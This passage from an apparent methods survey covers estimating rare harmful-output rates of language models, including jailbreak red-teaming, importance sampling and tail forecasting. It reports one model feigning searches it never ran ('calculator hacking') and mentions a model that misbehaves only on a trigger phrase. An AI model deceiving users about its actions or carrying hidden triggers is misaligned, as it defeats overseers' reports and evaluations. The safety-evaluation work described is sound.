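The ratio varies about 20-fold, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. Stratum weights would remove part of the gap, because hard prompts presumably have high scores. The results are not broken down by score, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain within a stratum. The zero for extremism is weak evidence of safety, since ruling out a rate of 4.6 in 100,000 would take about 65,000 failure-free tests by the rule of three.

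The Challenging Prompts were also a poor guide to whether a new model was better. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the sexual content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real traffic rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of these comparisons, and replaying recent conversations correctly predicted it in 12.

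Williams and colleagues tried to convert the test results into real rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of three earlier models. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the fit predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and the replay predicted 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4. The replay was more accurate than the fit for six of the nine kinds of content.

Public conversations resemble deployment prompts more closely than adversarial prompts do. Sheahan and Carroll used replies to WildChat prompts to predict rates of misbehaviour in real traffic for five OpenAI models. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of 11. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks. Its conversations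 date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages.

### Estimating importance weights with a classifier

An evaluator can correct the bias within a stratum by using more information than the score. Suppose the top stratum contains jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards, and plain requests. Jailbreaks produce harmful outputs 21% of the time, and plain requests 1% of the time. Jailbreaks make up 5% of the stratum's deployment prompts and 45% of its red-team prompts, so the overall harmful-output rate is 2% in deployment and 10% in red-teaming. Weighting each red-team jailbreak by 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, and each plain request by 0.95/0.55, or 1.73, brings the red-team average back to 2%.

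In general, the correct weight is $w(x) = D(x)/T(x)$, where T is the test source. A classifier can estimate this ratio directly from samples of the two kinds of prompt:

1. Combine $n_D$ deployment prompts with $n_T$ test prompts and label each by its origin. This step needs no judging.
2. Train a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that prompt x came from deployment.
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds c/(1 − c) equal $n_D D(x)/(n_T T(x))$. Rearranging gives

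$$\hat w(x) = \frac{n_T}{n_D}\cdot\frac{\hat c(x)}{1-\hat c(x)}.$$

The first factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this formula with cross-fitting, in which each prompt's weight comes from a classifier trained without that prompt. Otherwise the classifier could memorise which sample each prompt came from.

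Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested such weights on a system that identifies where a recording was made. They chose samples from 1,620 labelled recordings in various biased ways and tried to recover the system's accuracy on the whole set. The classifier weights worked well for samples of up to 300 recordings chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The weights overcorrected when the sample consisted of the central members of clusters. They had no effect when it consisted of the recordings the system was least sure about, probably because the small samples contained no confident predictions to give more weight to. This last sampling method is the closest to oversampling likely failures.

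### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually reduce precision. The standard measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which approximates how many unweighted draws from deployment would be equally informative. In the jailbreak example, 1,000 red-team prompts have an effective sample size of about 610.

This formula ignores the outcome. *balance* (2023), which describes software for correcting biased samples, notes that the underlying calculation assumes that weights and outcomes are uncorrelated. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the formula relies on so many approximations that it is hard to defend even as a rough guide.

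For a rare failure, the assumption can be badly wrong. If the weights are exact, the mean square of a weighted verdict is p times the average weight of deployment prompts that lead to harm, so the variance depends mainly on the weights of failures. In the example, just over half of deployment failures in the stratum are jailbreaks, which have low weights. The 1,000 red-team prompts therefore give about as much precision as 1,100 deployment prompts, while the formula gives 610. If most failures had large weights, the formula would instead overstate the precision.

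*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adds that the effective sample size is highly unreliable when a few weights are extremely large. If the sample happens to miss the prompts with the largest weights, the calculated effective sample size will be misleadingly high.

### Thin overlap and missing prompts

Weights are hardest to estimate for prompts that are common in deployment but rare in the test source. For these prompts c is close to 1, where the odds change very fast. Suppose the classifier is trained on 100,000 deployment prompts and 5,000 test prompts. A prompt with c = 0.99 has a weight of about 5, and one with c = 0.999 has a weight of about 50, so an error of less than 0.01 in c can change the weight tenfold. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that the resulting error in the weights can be arbitrarily large, however small the classifier's error is.

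High accuracy in telling test prompts from deployment prompts is a bad sign for estimating the ratio between their distributions. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that when two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their ratio poorly. In a one-dimensional test where the classifier had the correct form, the estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples, and a linear reduction in error required exponentially more data. They got better estimates by building a chain of intermediate datasets, estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the results. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains that if the samples do not overlap at all, the classifier cannot learn how fast the ratio changes between them.

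The transcripts classified by Williams and colleagues show how serious this could be. The model judged 94.6% of real transcripts to be real use, but only 1.1% of those from the test it found hardest to recognise. To represent real traffic, that 1.1% would need an average weight of about 85. Ten thousand such tests would have an effective sample size of at most about 125. (The model saw the replies as well as the prompts, so prompts alone might overlap more.)

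A common remedy is to cap the weights. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that weights learned by classification can give accurate averages when suitably truncated. But a cap gives too little weight to the deployment prompts that the test source under-represents, which introduces bias.

If a kind of prompt never appears in the test source, weighting can't correct for its absence. Suppose 10% of the deployment prompts in the top stratum are long sessions with tools, which fail 11% of the time, and the other 90% are short chats, which fail 1% of the time. The stratum's failure rate is still 2%. A red team that writes only short chats can at best estimate the 1%, so the evaluator would miss half of the stratum's failure rate, however many prompts the team wrote. Test prompts that never occur in deployment get a weight of zero, so they waste tests but don't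 bias the estimate.

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial on the medical version of the problem, uses the term positivity for the requirement that every relevant kind of patient could appear in the trial. An evaluator can look for violations by reading the deployment prompts for which c is closest to 1. The other main condition is that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome in the trial and the target population. Testing this condition requires outcomes from the target population.

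The two conditions are hard to meet together. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains the general tradeoff. Adding characteristics makes it more plausible that the groups match once those characteristics are held fixed, but makes overlap less likely. Matching prompts on their full text is one extreme. Identical text has the same failure rate in both sources, provided the system, its tools and the judge are the same, but almost no text appears in both. Score strata are the other extreme, with plenty of overlap but no guarantee of equal rates. Useful weights probably depend on a few features that affect both the failure rate and the choice of test prompts, such as language, conversation length and whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

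### Doubly robust estimates

An evaluator can also predict failures. Let $\hat m(x)$ be a model's estimate of the chance that prompt x leads to harm. The doubly robust estimator averages these predictions over the deployment pool, then uses the weighted test results to correct them:

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{pool}} \hat m(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{test}} \hat w(x_j)\,\big(Y_j - \hat m(x_j)\big).$$

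If the test source covers deployment, and the evaluator fits $\hat w$ and $\hat m$ on separate data, the bias follows in two steps:

1. The true weights w turn an average over the test source into an average over deployment. The first sum therefore has expectation $\mathbb{E}_T[w\hat m]$, and the target rate is $\mathbb{E}_T[w r]$.
2. Adding the expected correction and subtracting the target rate gives

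$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_T\big[(\hat w - w)(r - \hat m)\big].$$

The doubly robust estimate has no bias if either the weights or the predictions are right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is small because it depends on the product of their errors. Suppose that in the jailbreak example the evaluator predicts a failure rate of 15% for jailbreaks instead of 21%, and gives them a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.11, but gets everything else right. Using only the predictions gives a stratum rate of 1.7%, and using only the weights gives 2.4%. The doubly robust estimate is 2.1%, close to the true 2%.

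*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on ratings of AI conversations. In one experiment, the source conversations were on controversial topics and the target conversations were unguided, with helpfulness rated from 1 to 100. Ignoring this difference gave an average error of 1.3 points. Plain reweighting raised the error to 25.5 points, perhaps partly because the weights were not rescaled to average one. The best doubly robust version had an error of 0.5 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

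On a second dataset, with people's ratings of harmfulness, those intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time. Plain reweighting managed 7%, and a doubly robust version that built its weights from separately trained models managed 32%. The better version chose the weights directly, minimising the average of $\hat w^2$ over the source data minus twice the average of $\hat w$ over the target data. Apart from a constant, this is the mean squared error of the weights themselves, so it penalises the large errors that a classifier's accuracy can hide. (The full method also corrects for missing ratings.)

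These experiments estimated average ratings, where every item is informative. For a rare harm, the predictions would be based on a handful of failures. The estimator also can't correct for a difference in failure rates between prompts that look the same to both models, or provide results for prompts missing from the test source.

### Sensitivity bounds

When the evaluator cannot measure the differences between sources, the alternative is to ask how large they could be. If each deployment rate $p_h$ lies between $L_h$ and $U_h$, then

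$$\sum_h W_h L_h \;\le\; p \;\le\; \sum_h W_h U_h.$$

Suppose the evaluator has reliable rates for the lower two strata and believes that red-team prompts in the top stratum produce harmful outputs between one and ten times as often as deployment prompts there. If the red-team rate is 10%, the deployment rate in that stratum is between 1% and 10%, and the target rate is between 0.000127 and 0.001027. The upper end of that range is about eight times the lower end, and testing more red-team prompts would hardly narrow it.

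The calculation can also start from the developer's limit. If the limit were 1 failure in 2,000 prompts, the top stratum's deployment rate would have to be below 4.7%. The system would meet the limit only if red-team prompts failed at least 2.1 times as often as deployment prompts with similar scores. Reviewers can debate that assumption more easily than an estimate alone.

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues used one centre in a hepatitis C trial to predict the treatment's effect at another, and set bounds on the possible bias using the differences observed among all ten centres. An evaluator could similarly set bounds by comparing failure rates at the same score across several red teams. Dahabreh and colleagues subtract the assumed bias from the average outcome, which they say best suits continuous, unbounded outcomes. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, subtraction could easily give a negative number,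 so bounds on the ratio are safer.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, suggest a way to set bounds from data. Across 680 replications of social science experiments, they found that reweighting by age, education and similar variables did not fully explain differences between sites. But on a standardised scale, the unexplained shift was often smaller than the measured one, so the measured shift could serve as a bound on it. They limit this approach to studies that were designed to be alike and differed for many small reasons. They warn against using it when researchers deliberately recruit a different kind of participant, which is similar to a red team deliberately choosing a different kind of prompt.

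A modest number of real prompts is more useful than a carefully argued bound. If the evaluator tested 1,000 deployment prompts from the top stratum, about 20 would fail, so the estimate of that stratum's failure rate would have a relative error of about 22%.

### Drift

Even a log of real prompts stops matching deployment as usage changes. If the evaluator uses last month's stratum weights $W_h'$ instead of the current weights $W_h$, but has the correct current failure rates $p_h$, the bias is $\sum_h (W_h' - W_h)\,p_h$. Suppose the share of prompts above the old 99th-percentile score rises from 1% to 2%, and the bottom stratum's share falls by one percentage point. The target rate becomes 0.000427, but the old weights give 0.000227, which is 47% too low.

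This kind of drift is easy to correct because it requires no judging. Scoring 10,000 recent prompts would yield about 200 above the old cut, enough to estimate the new weight with a relative error of 7%. If the evaluator reuses old failure rates, the cuts must stay at the same scores. Moving the cut to the new 99th percentile would again give a stratum with 1% of prompts, but last month's 2% failure rate would no longer apply to it.

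A change in failure rates within strata is harder to notice. If a new jailbreak spread and doubled the top stratum's rate to 4%, the target rate would also rise to about 0.000427, but the score distribution might not change, so evaluators would need new labels to detect the increase.

Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts and other settings may explain some of this. They sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

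When they forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2, however, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the actual rate was 35.2. The change in prompts alone would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. The same prompt can have a different failure rate if the tools or settings around the model differ.

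They also caution that their results do not show that the method would still work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded. Users given a new tool may send kinds of prompts that earlier logs do not contain, and reweighting those logs cannot estimate how often the model fails on such prompts.

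## Estimating a failure probability for each prompt

Most of the pool calculations above assumed that each prompt always gets the same verdict. Chat models usually sample their answers, so each prompt x has a probability r(x) of producing a harmful answer, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. How much an evaluator can learn from a set of prompts depends on how much r(x) varies among them.

### Variance over prompts and over outputs

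Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts from D, samples K outputs for each, and averages all the verdicts. For a given prompt, the average of its K verdicts has mean r(x) and variance r(x)(1 − r(x))/K. The law of total variance then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(r(X)) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r(X)(1-r(X))\big]}{K}\right].$$

The first term is the variance over prompts and the second is the variance over outputs. Sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for ordinary benchmarks. In its example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, and further answers can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds.

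Let ρ be the share of a single verdict's variance that comes from differences between prompts, Var(r(X))/(p(1 − p)). By the same algebra as for the explained share of a score,

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{second output harmful} \mid \text{first output harmful}) - p}{1-p}.$$

For a rare harm, ρ is almost exactly the probability that a prompt which failed once will fail again when rerun. An evaluator can therefore estimate ρ by rerunning each prompt that failed, which takes very few tests. ρ is also an upper limit on the explained share R² of any score computed from the prompt, because such a score cannot predict differences between two runs of the same prompt.

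### Systems with the same target rate

Three systems with the same target rate of 1 in 10,000 can need very different tests. The table gives the relative error of the estimate when the evaluator runs each prompt in a 10,000-prompt pool K times.

| Outputs per prompt (K) | Always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 | Fails 1% of the time on 1 prompt in 100 | Fails 1 time in 10,000 on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
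| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 33% | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 14% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 3% |

The pool is nearly useless for the system that always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000, because it contains only one such prompt on average. It is more than enough for the system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every run, whichever prompt it gets, since running a single prompt a million times would estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%.

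Rerunning a whole test to see how much the result changes can therefore be misleading. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this measures only the variance over outputs. If a system always fails on the same prompts, every rerun gives the same number, and the estimate looks perfectly precise even when its relative error is 100%.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words, does not solve the problem either. Miller warns that it can move variance from outputs to prompts or bias the estimate. At temperature zero, a system that normally fails 1 time in 10,000 on every prompt might never fail, although users who get answers sampled at a higher temperature would still see failures.

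*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

The probability of harm also varies a lot between similar prompts, so running one wording many times is a poor substitute for testing many wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request, Llama's estimated probability of harm was 1.3 in 10 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording. These estimates come from importance sampling, which can give too low a figure if it misses some kinds of failure.

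### When repeated outputs are worth their cost

Let $c_x$ be the cost of obtaining one more prompt and $c_y$ the cost of running and judging one output. With a budget B, the evaluator can afford n = B/(c_x + Kc_y) prompts. The best K follows in two steps:

1. The variance is proportional to $\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)(c_x + Kc_y)$.
2. Only two terms of this product depend on K, namely $\rho K c_y$ and $(1-\rho)c_x/K$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

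$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_x}{c_y}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If prompts come free from a large log, one output per prompt is best. If each prompt is a simulated office with files and tools, which costs five dollars to build and ten cents to run, the evaluator should run each prompt about 50 times when ρ is 2%, but only seven times when ρ is 50%.

Repeated runs can also help when a stratum has too few prompts. In the earlier example with a pool of 100,000, the top stratum held only 1,000 prompts, but Neyman allocation assigned it 2,537 tests. If every prompt in that stratum failed 2% of the time, second and third runs would be as good as new prompts, and the relative error would fall from 27% to 24%. The extra runs would add no information if 2% of the prompts always failed and the others never did.

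### Importance sampling over outputs

When r(x) is very small, estimating the failure probability of even a single prompt takes many samples. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. The evaluator keeps the prompt fixed and samples answers from a proposal, which here is a variant of the model that is more prone to fail.

Unlike D(x), the probability of an output is known, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the importance weight is exactly

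$$w(y) = \prod_t \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where P is the model under test, Q is the variant, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. As with prompts, the estimate is unbiased only if the variant can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

In a conversation of several turns, the importance weight is a product over the model's turns only. If a simulated user writes the replies, their probabilities given the conversation so far are the same under both models, so they cancel. The evaluator needs the token probabilities of both models, which usually requires access to their parameters.

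Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of this estimate into two parts. Let b be the variant's failure rate and k the number of answers sampled. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}{r^2} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-b}{b} + \frac{\chi^2}{b}\right].$$

The first part is large when the variant seldom fails. In the second part, χ² measures how much the variant's mix of harmful answers differs from the original model's. If the mixes were identical and the variant failed half the time, 100 samples would give a relative error of 10%, whatever the true rate. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, direct sampling would need a million samples for the same precision.

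Gains in practice have been smaller. On five open models, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 500 or 1,000 weighted samples with direct counts from 10,000 samples. The two generally agreed, so importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This is a weak test for the rarest failures, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the direct count averages one failure and has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also left out requests where the direct count was zero.

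Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with rates as low as about 1 in a billion according to independent reference values. For events that were defined by the presence of particular tokens and rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the compute needed to prepare the variant. The estimates were still rough. On average over these events, 95% of repeated estimates using 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

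### Failures the proposal rarely produces

The most serious problem with importance sampling over outputs is that the variant may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 tries. A fifth of these failures are of one type and the rest are of another. The variant produces the first type half the time and the second type once in a million tries.

In 1,000 samples from the variant, the evaluator will see about 500 failures of the first type. Each has a weight of 0.00002/0.5, or 0.00004, so the estimate is 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. Its apparent relative error is only 3%. In about one evaluation in 1,000, a failure of the second type will appear with a weight of 80 and raise the estimate to about 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The method is unbiased because these rare overestimates offset the underestimates that almost every other evaluation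 gives.

Yang and colleagues note that the observed weights cannot show whether the variant covers types of failure that have not appeared. The evaluator can limit the resulting error by drawing a tenth of the answers from the original model and computing all weights relative to the resulting mixture, which keeps every weight at or below 10. But the original model is no more likely than before to produce the missing type of failure, so the estimate will usually still be too low.

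Reichherzer and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026, with insecure code as the failure. They also proposed an estimator that is less sensitive to it. They use a family of variants that runs from the model under test to versions that fail often, and work in three steps:

1. Choose one variant that fails often but not nearly always, and judge 1,024 of its outputs.
2. For each failure, compute how fast the logarithm of its probability changes along the family. The token probabilities supply this. The average over the failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate, because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs.
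3. Follow a straight line with that slope back to the model under test.

In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed, or 12%. If each step back along the family of models cut the failure rate fivefold, a model five steps back would fail about once in 26,000 tries. A 10% error in the slope of the log failure rate would change that estimate by a factor of about 2.2.

Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling as a cross-check. The next table shows five of the 12 cases in which the model wrote whole functions, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match. Coverage is the share of the target model's observed failures whose exact code also appeared among the variant's failures.

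| Failures per 100,000 (direct count) | Coverage | Straight line | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |

With low coverage, importance sampling's estimates could be far too low or far too high. In the first row its estimate was 77 times too low, and its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count. With coverage of 90% or more, importance sampling was more accurate than the straight line in every case. An evaluator would not know which situation applied, because measuring coverage requires the many direct samples that the method is meant to avoid. The straight line also assumes that the slope stays the same all the way back, which no one can check from the sampled variant alone. All the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of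 code.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

An evaluator can avoid the problem of a mismatched variant by sampling only from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also from October 2026, adapts a method from physics that works much like stratified sampling of half-finished answers:

1. Start N answers to the same prompt, each with weight 1/N, and let the model write the first few tokens of each.
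2. Group the partial answers by a signal of where they are heading, such as the model's internal activations or a harm score.
3. Give each group about the same number of answers by copying some and dropping others. Share the group's total weight equally among its new members.
4. Let the model continue, and repeat steps 2 and 3 at each checkpoint.
5. Judge the finished answers and add up the weights of the harmful ones.

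The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, because no step changes the average weight that leads to harm. The groups affect only the variance, as strata do.

In the main test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, the best grouping was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the harm score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, probably because a few opening words reveal little about how a story will end.

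A single run with the best grouping had a relative error of about 160%, so an average of 40 runs would typically be off by about 25%. The average of the 40 runs came within 4% of the reference value, which makes the method look more accurate than it is. The reference value was based on only about 13 failures. On the same task, estimates from the method of Angell and colleagues varied more than those from direct sampling would have.

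The weighted ensemble has its clearest advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. The researchers first estimated the rate of a narrow class of toxic stories, then reused the same samples for a broader class that was 6.6 times as common. The two methods that rely on a proposal gave estimates about 60% too low for the broader class, because they had concentrated on the narrow one. The best weighted ensemble estimates were off by no more than about 2%.

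In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut an answer at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version so that unusual answers become more common. They repeat this with several strengths of bias and combine the samples to estimate probabilities under the original model. They used the method to study how often a very small model writes text that is hard to read. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

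All of these methods require care when testing agents that can act in the world. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

### From single prompts to the target rate

An evaluator can combine either kind of output-level estimate with quantile strata by replacing each tested prompt's verdict with the estimate of r(x) and keeping the same stratum weights. This reduces the variance over outputs but leaves the variance over prompts unchanged, so it helps only if ρ is well below 1.

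In the three-stratum example, suppose all prompts in a stratum have the same failure probability, so that ρ is 1.7%. If the evaluator knew r(x) exactly for 10,000 random prompts, the relative error would be about 9%, compared with 66% from sampling one output per prompt. But estimating r(x) from 500 outputs per prompt would take 5 million outputs.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

Estimates of r(x) can also be used to predict prompts that the evaluator has not seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how high r(x) will be for the worst of n deployment prompts, when the evaluator has tested only m. Their method has four steps:

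1. Estimate r(x) for each of the m prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log r), which rises as r rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that ψ belongs to the Gumbel family, whose upper tail falls off exponentially, so −log r for the 1-in-n prompt shrinks as a power of n.

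Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in rarity changes the exponent from −6 to −4, which multiplies it by two thirds. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase also multiplies the exponent by two thirds.

| One prompt in | Failure probability of at least | Share of prompts times probability |
|---|---|---|
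| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column shows roughly how much prompts of each rarity add to the target rate. If the forecast is right, about 90% of the harm comes from prompts in the top 0.1%. A random test of 1,000 prompts would contain only about one of them.

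Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest failure probability among n prompts, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, and the chance of at least one harmful output when each of n prompts is run once. Averaged over random sets of prompts, the third quantity is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the target rate, so for a given n it depends only on p.

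### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to four Claude models. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could compute from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling. They compared their method with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

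Forecasts of the highest probability missed by a factor of about 50 on average (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with about 230 for the simpler method. The errors varied widely. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

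Forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold were typically off by a factor of about 6. The simpler method was off by a factor of several thousand, because a moderate error in the height of the tail causes a huge error in how many prompts cross a high threshold. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output were typically off by a factor of about 20 with 1,000 test queries.

Some of the error in forecasting a maximum is unavoidable because the maximum is random. Even a perfect forecast of the 1-in-n level would be too low 63% of the time, since that is the chance that n prompts include at least one above it. The actual forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the risk, which is better than underestimating it in a safety test.

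In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. This version needed 100 to 500 answers per query, and they suggest using importance sampling to reduce that number. Angell and colleagues combined forecasting with importance sampling, using their estimates of r(x) for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both.

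### What a sample cannot reveal about the tail

The forecasts depend on two main assumptions. The first is that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The second is that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the far tail. In their experiments, deployment was at most 1,000 times as large as the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking that directly would take millions or billions of queries.

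Extreme value theory describes what happens as samples grow without limit, but it does not specify how large a sample must be before the pattern appears. In the earlier example, the system always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000. If its failure probability on every other prompt is far below one in a billion, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the failing ones. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary prompts, and a line through them could fit perfectly and still predict almost no risk. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase would produce this result.

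*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proposes changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the tasks into a small set and a large one, fit the line to risk scores from the small set, and train the model to reduce the line's errors on the large set. To keep the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, they apply a task's correction only when it would lower that task's risk score. This could make the tail smoother for the kinds of task in the training data, but a kind of task missing from that data could still make the tail irregular.

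With quantile strata, an evaluator can look further into the tail using the same number of tests. For example, from a pool of 100,000 prompts, they could estimate r(x) for the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the most dangerous prompts are among them, the ten highest probabilities describe the top 1 in 10,000 of the pool, whereas the ten highest from 1,000 random prompts describe only the top 1 in 100. This approach would still miss dangerous prompts with low scores.

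## Confidence limits, unseen failures and judge errors

A stratum of low-scoring prompts may contain dangerous ones even if no sampled prompt produced a failure, so a safe upper limit on the target rate has to allow for them. A 95% upper confidence limit is calculated by a method that gives a value at or above the true rate in at least 95% of evaluations, whatever that rate is. Neyman allocation reduces the variance of the estimate, but it can give a higher upper limit than simple random sampling would.

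### A precise estimate with a high limit

With 10,000 draws in the Neyman proportions, about 60% of evaluations of the three-stratum example find no failures in either lower stratum. The table shows a typical result.

| Stratum | Tests | Failures | 95% upper limit on rate | Contribution to p at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 5,157 | 0 | 0.00058 | 0.00052 |
| Next 9% | 2,306 | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.00012 |
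| Top 1% | 2,537 | 51 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| Total | 10,000 | 51 | | 0.00089 |

By the rule of three, the bottom stratum could have a failure rate as high as 0.00058. Since it has 90% of the traffic, it could contribute 0.00052, more than twice the true p of 0.000227. Adding the three limits gives 0.00089, about four times the true rate.

An evaluator who drew 10,000 prompts at random would typically see two failures, which give an exact upper limit of 0.00063. Neyman allocation cuts the relative error from 66% to 24% but gives a higher limit than random sampling. This is because the variance depends on the bottom stratum's tiny true rate, while the limit depends on the rates that the tests cannot rule out. Random sampling would put about 9,000 tests in that stratum and rule out more of those rates.

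### Why normal intervals fail

The usual shortcut for an upper confidence limit is to add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. In the typical result above, the estimate is 0.00020 and the limit would be 0.00025. The two strata without failures have an estimated variance of zero, so the calculation treats their rates as known to be zero.

In the example, this nominal 95% limit is above the true rate in only about 83% of evaluations. If the bottom stratum's rate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, that share would fall to about 57%.

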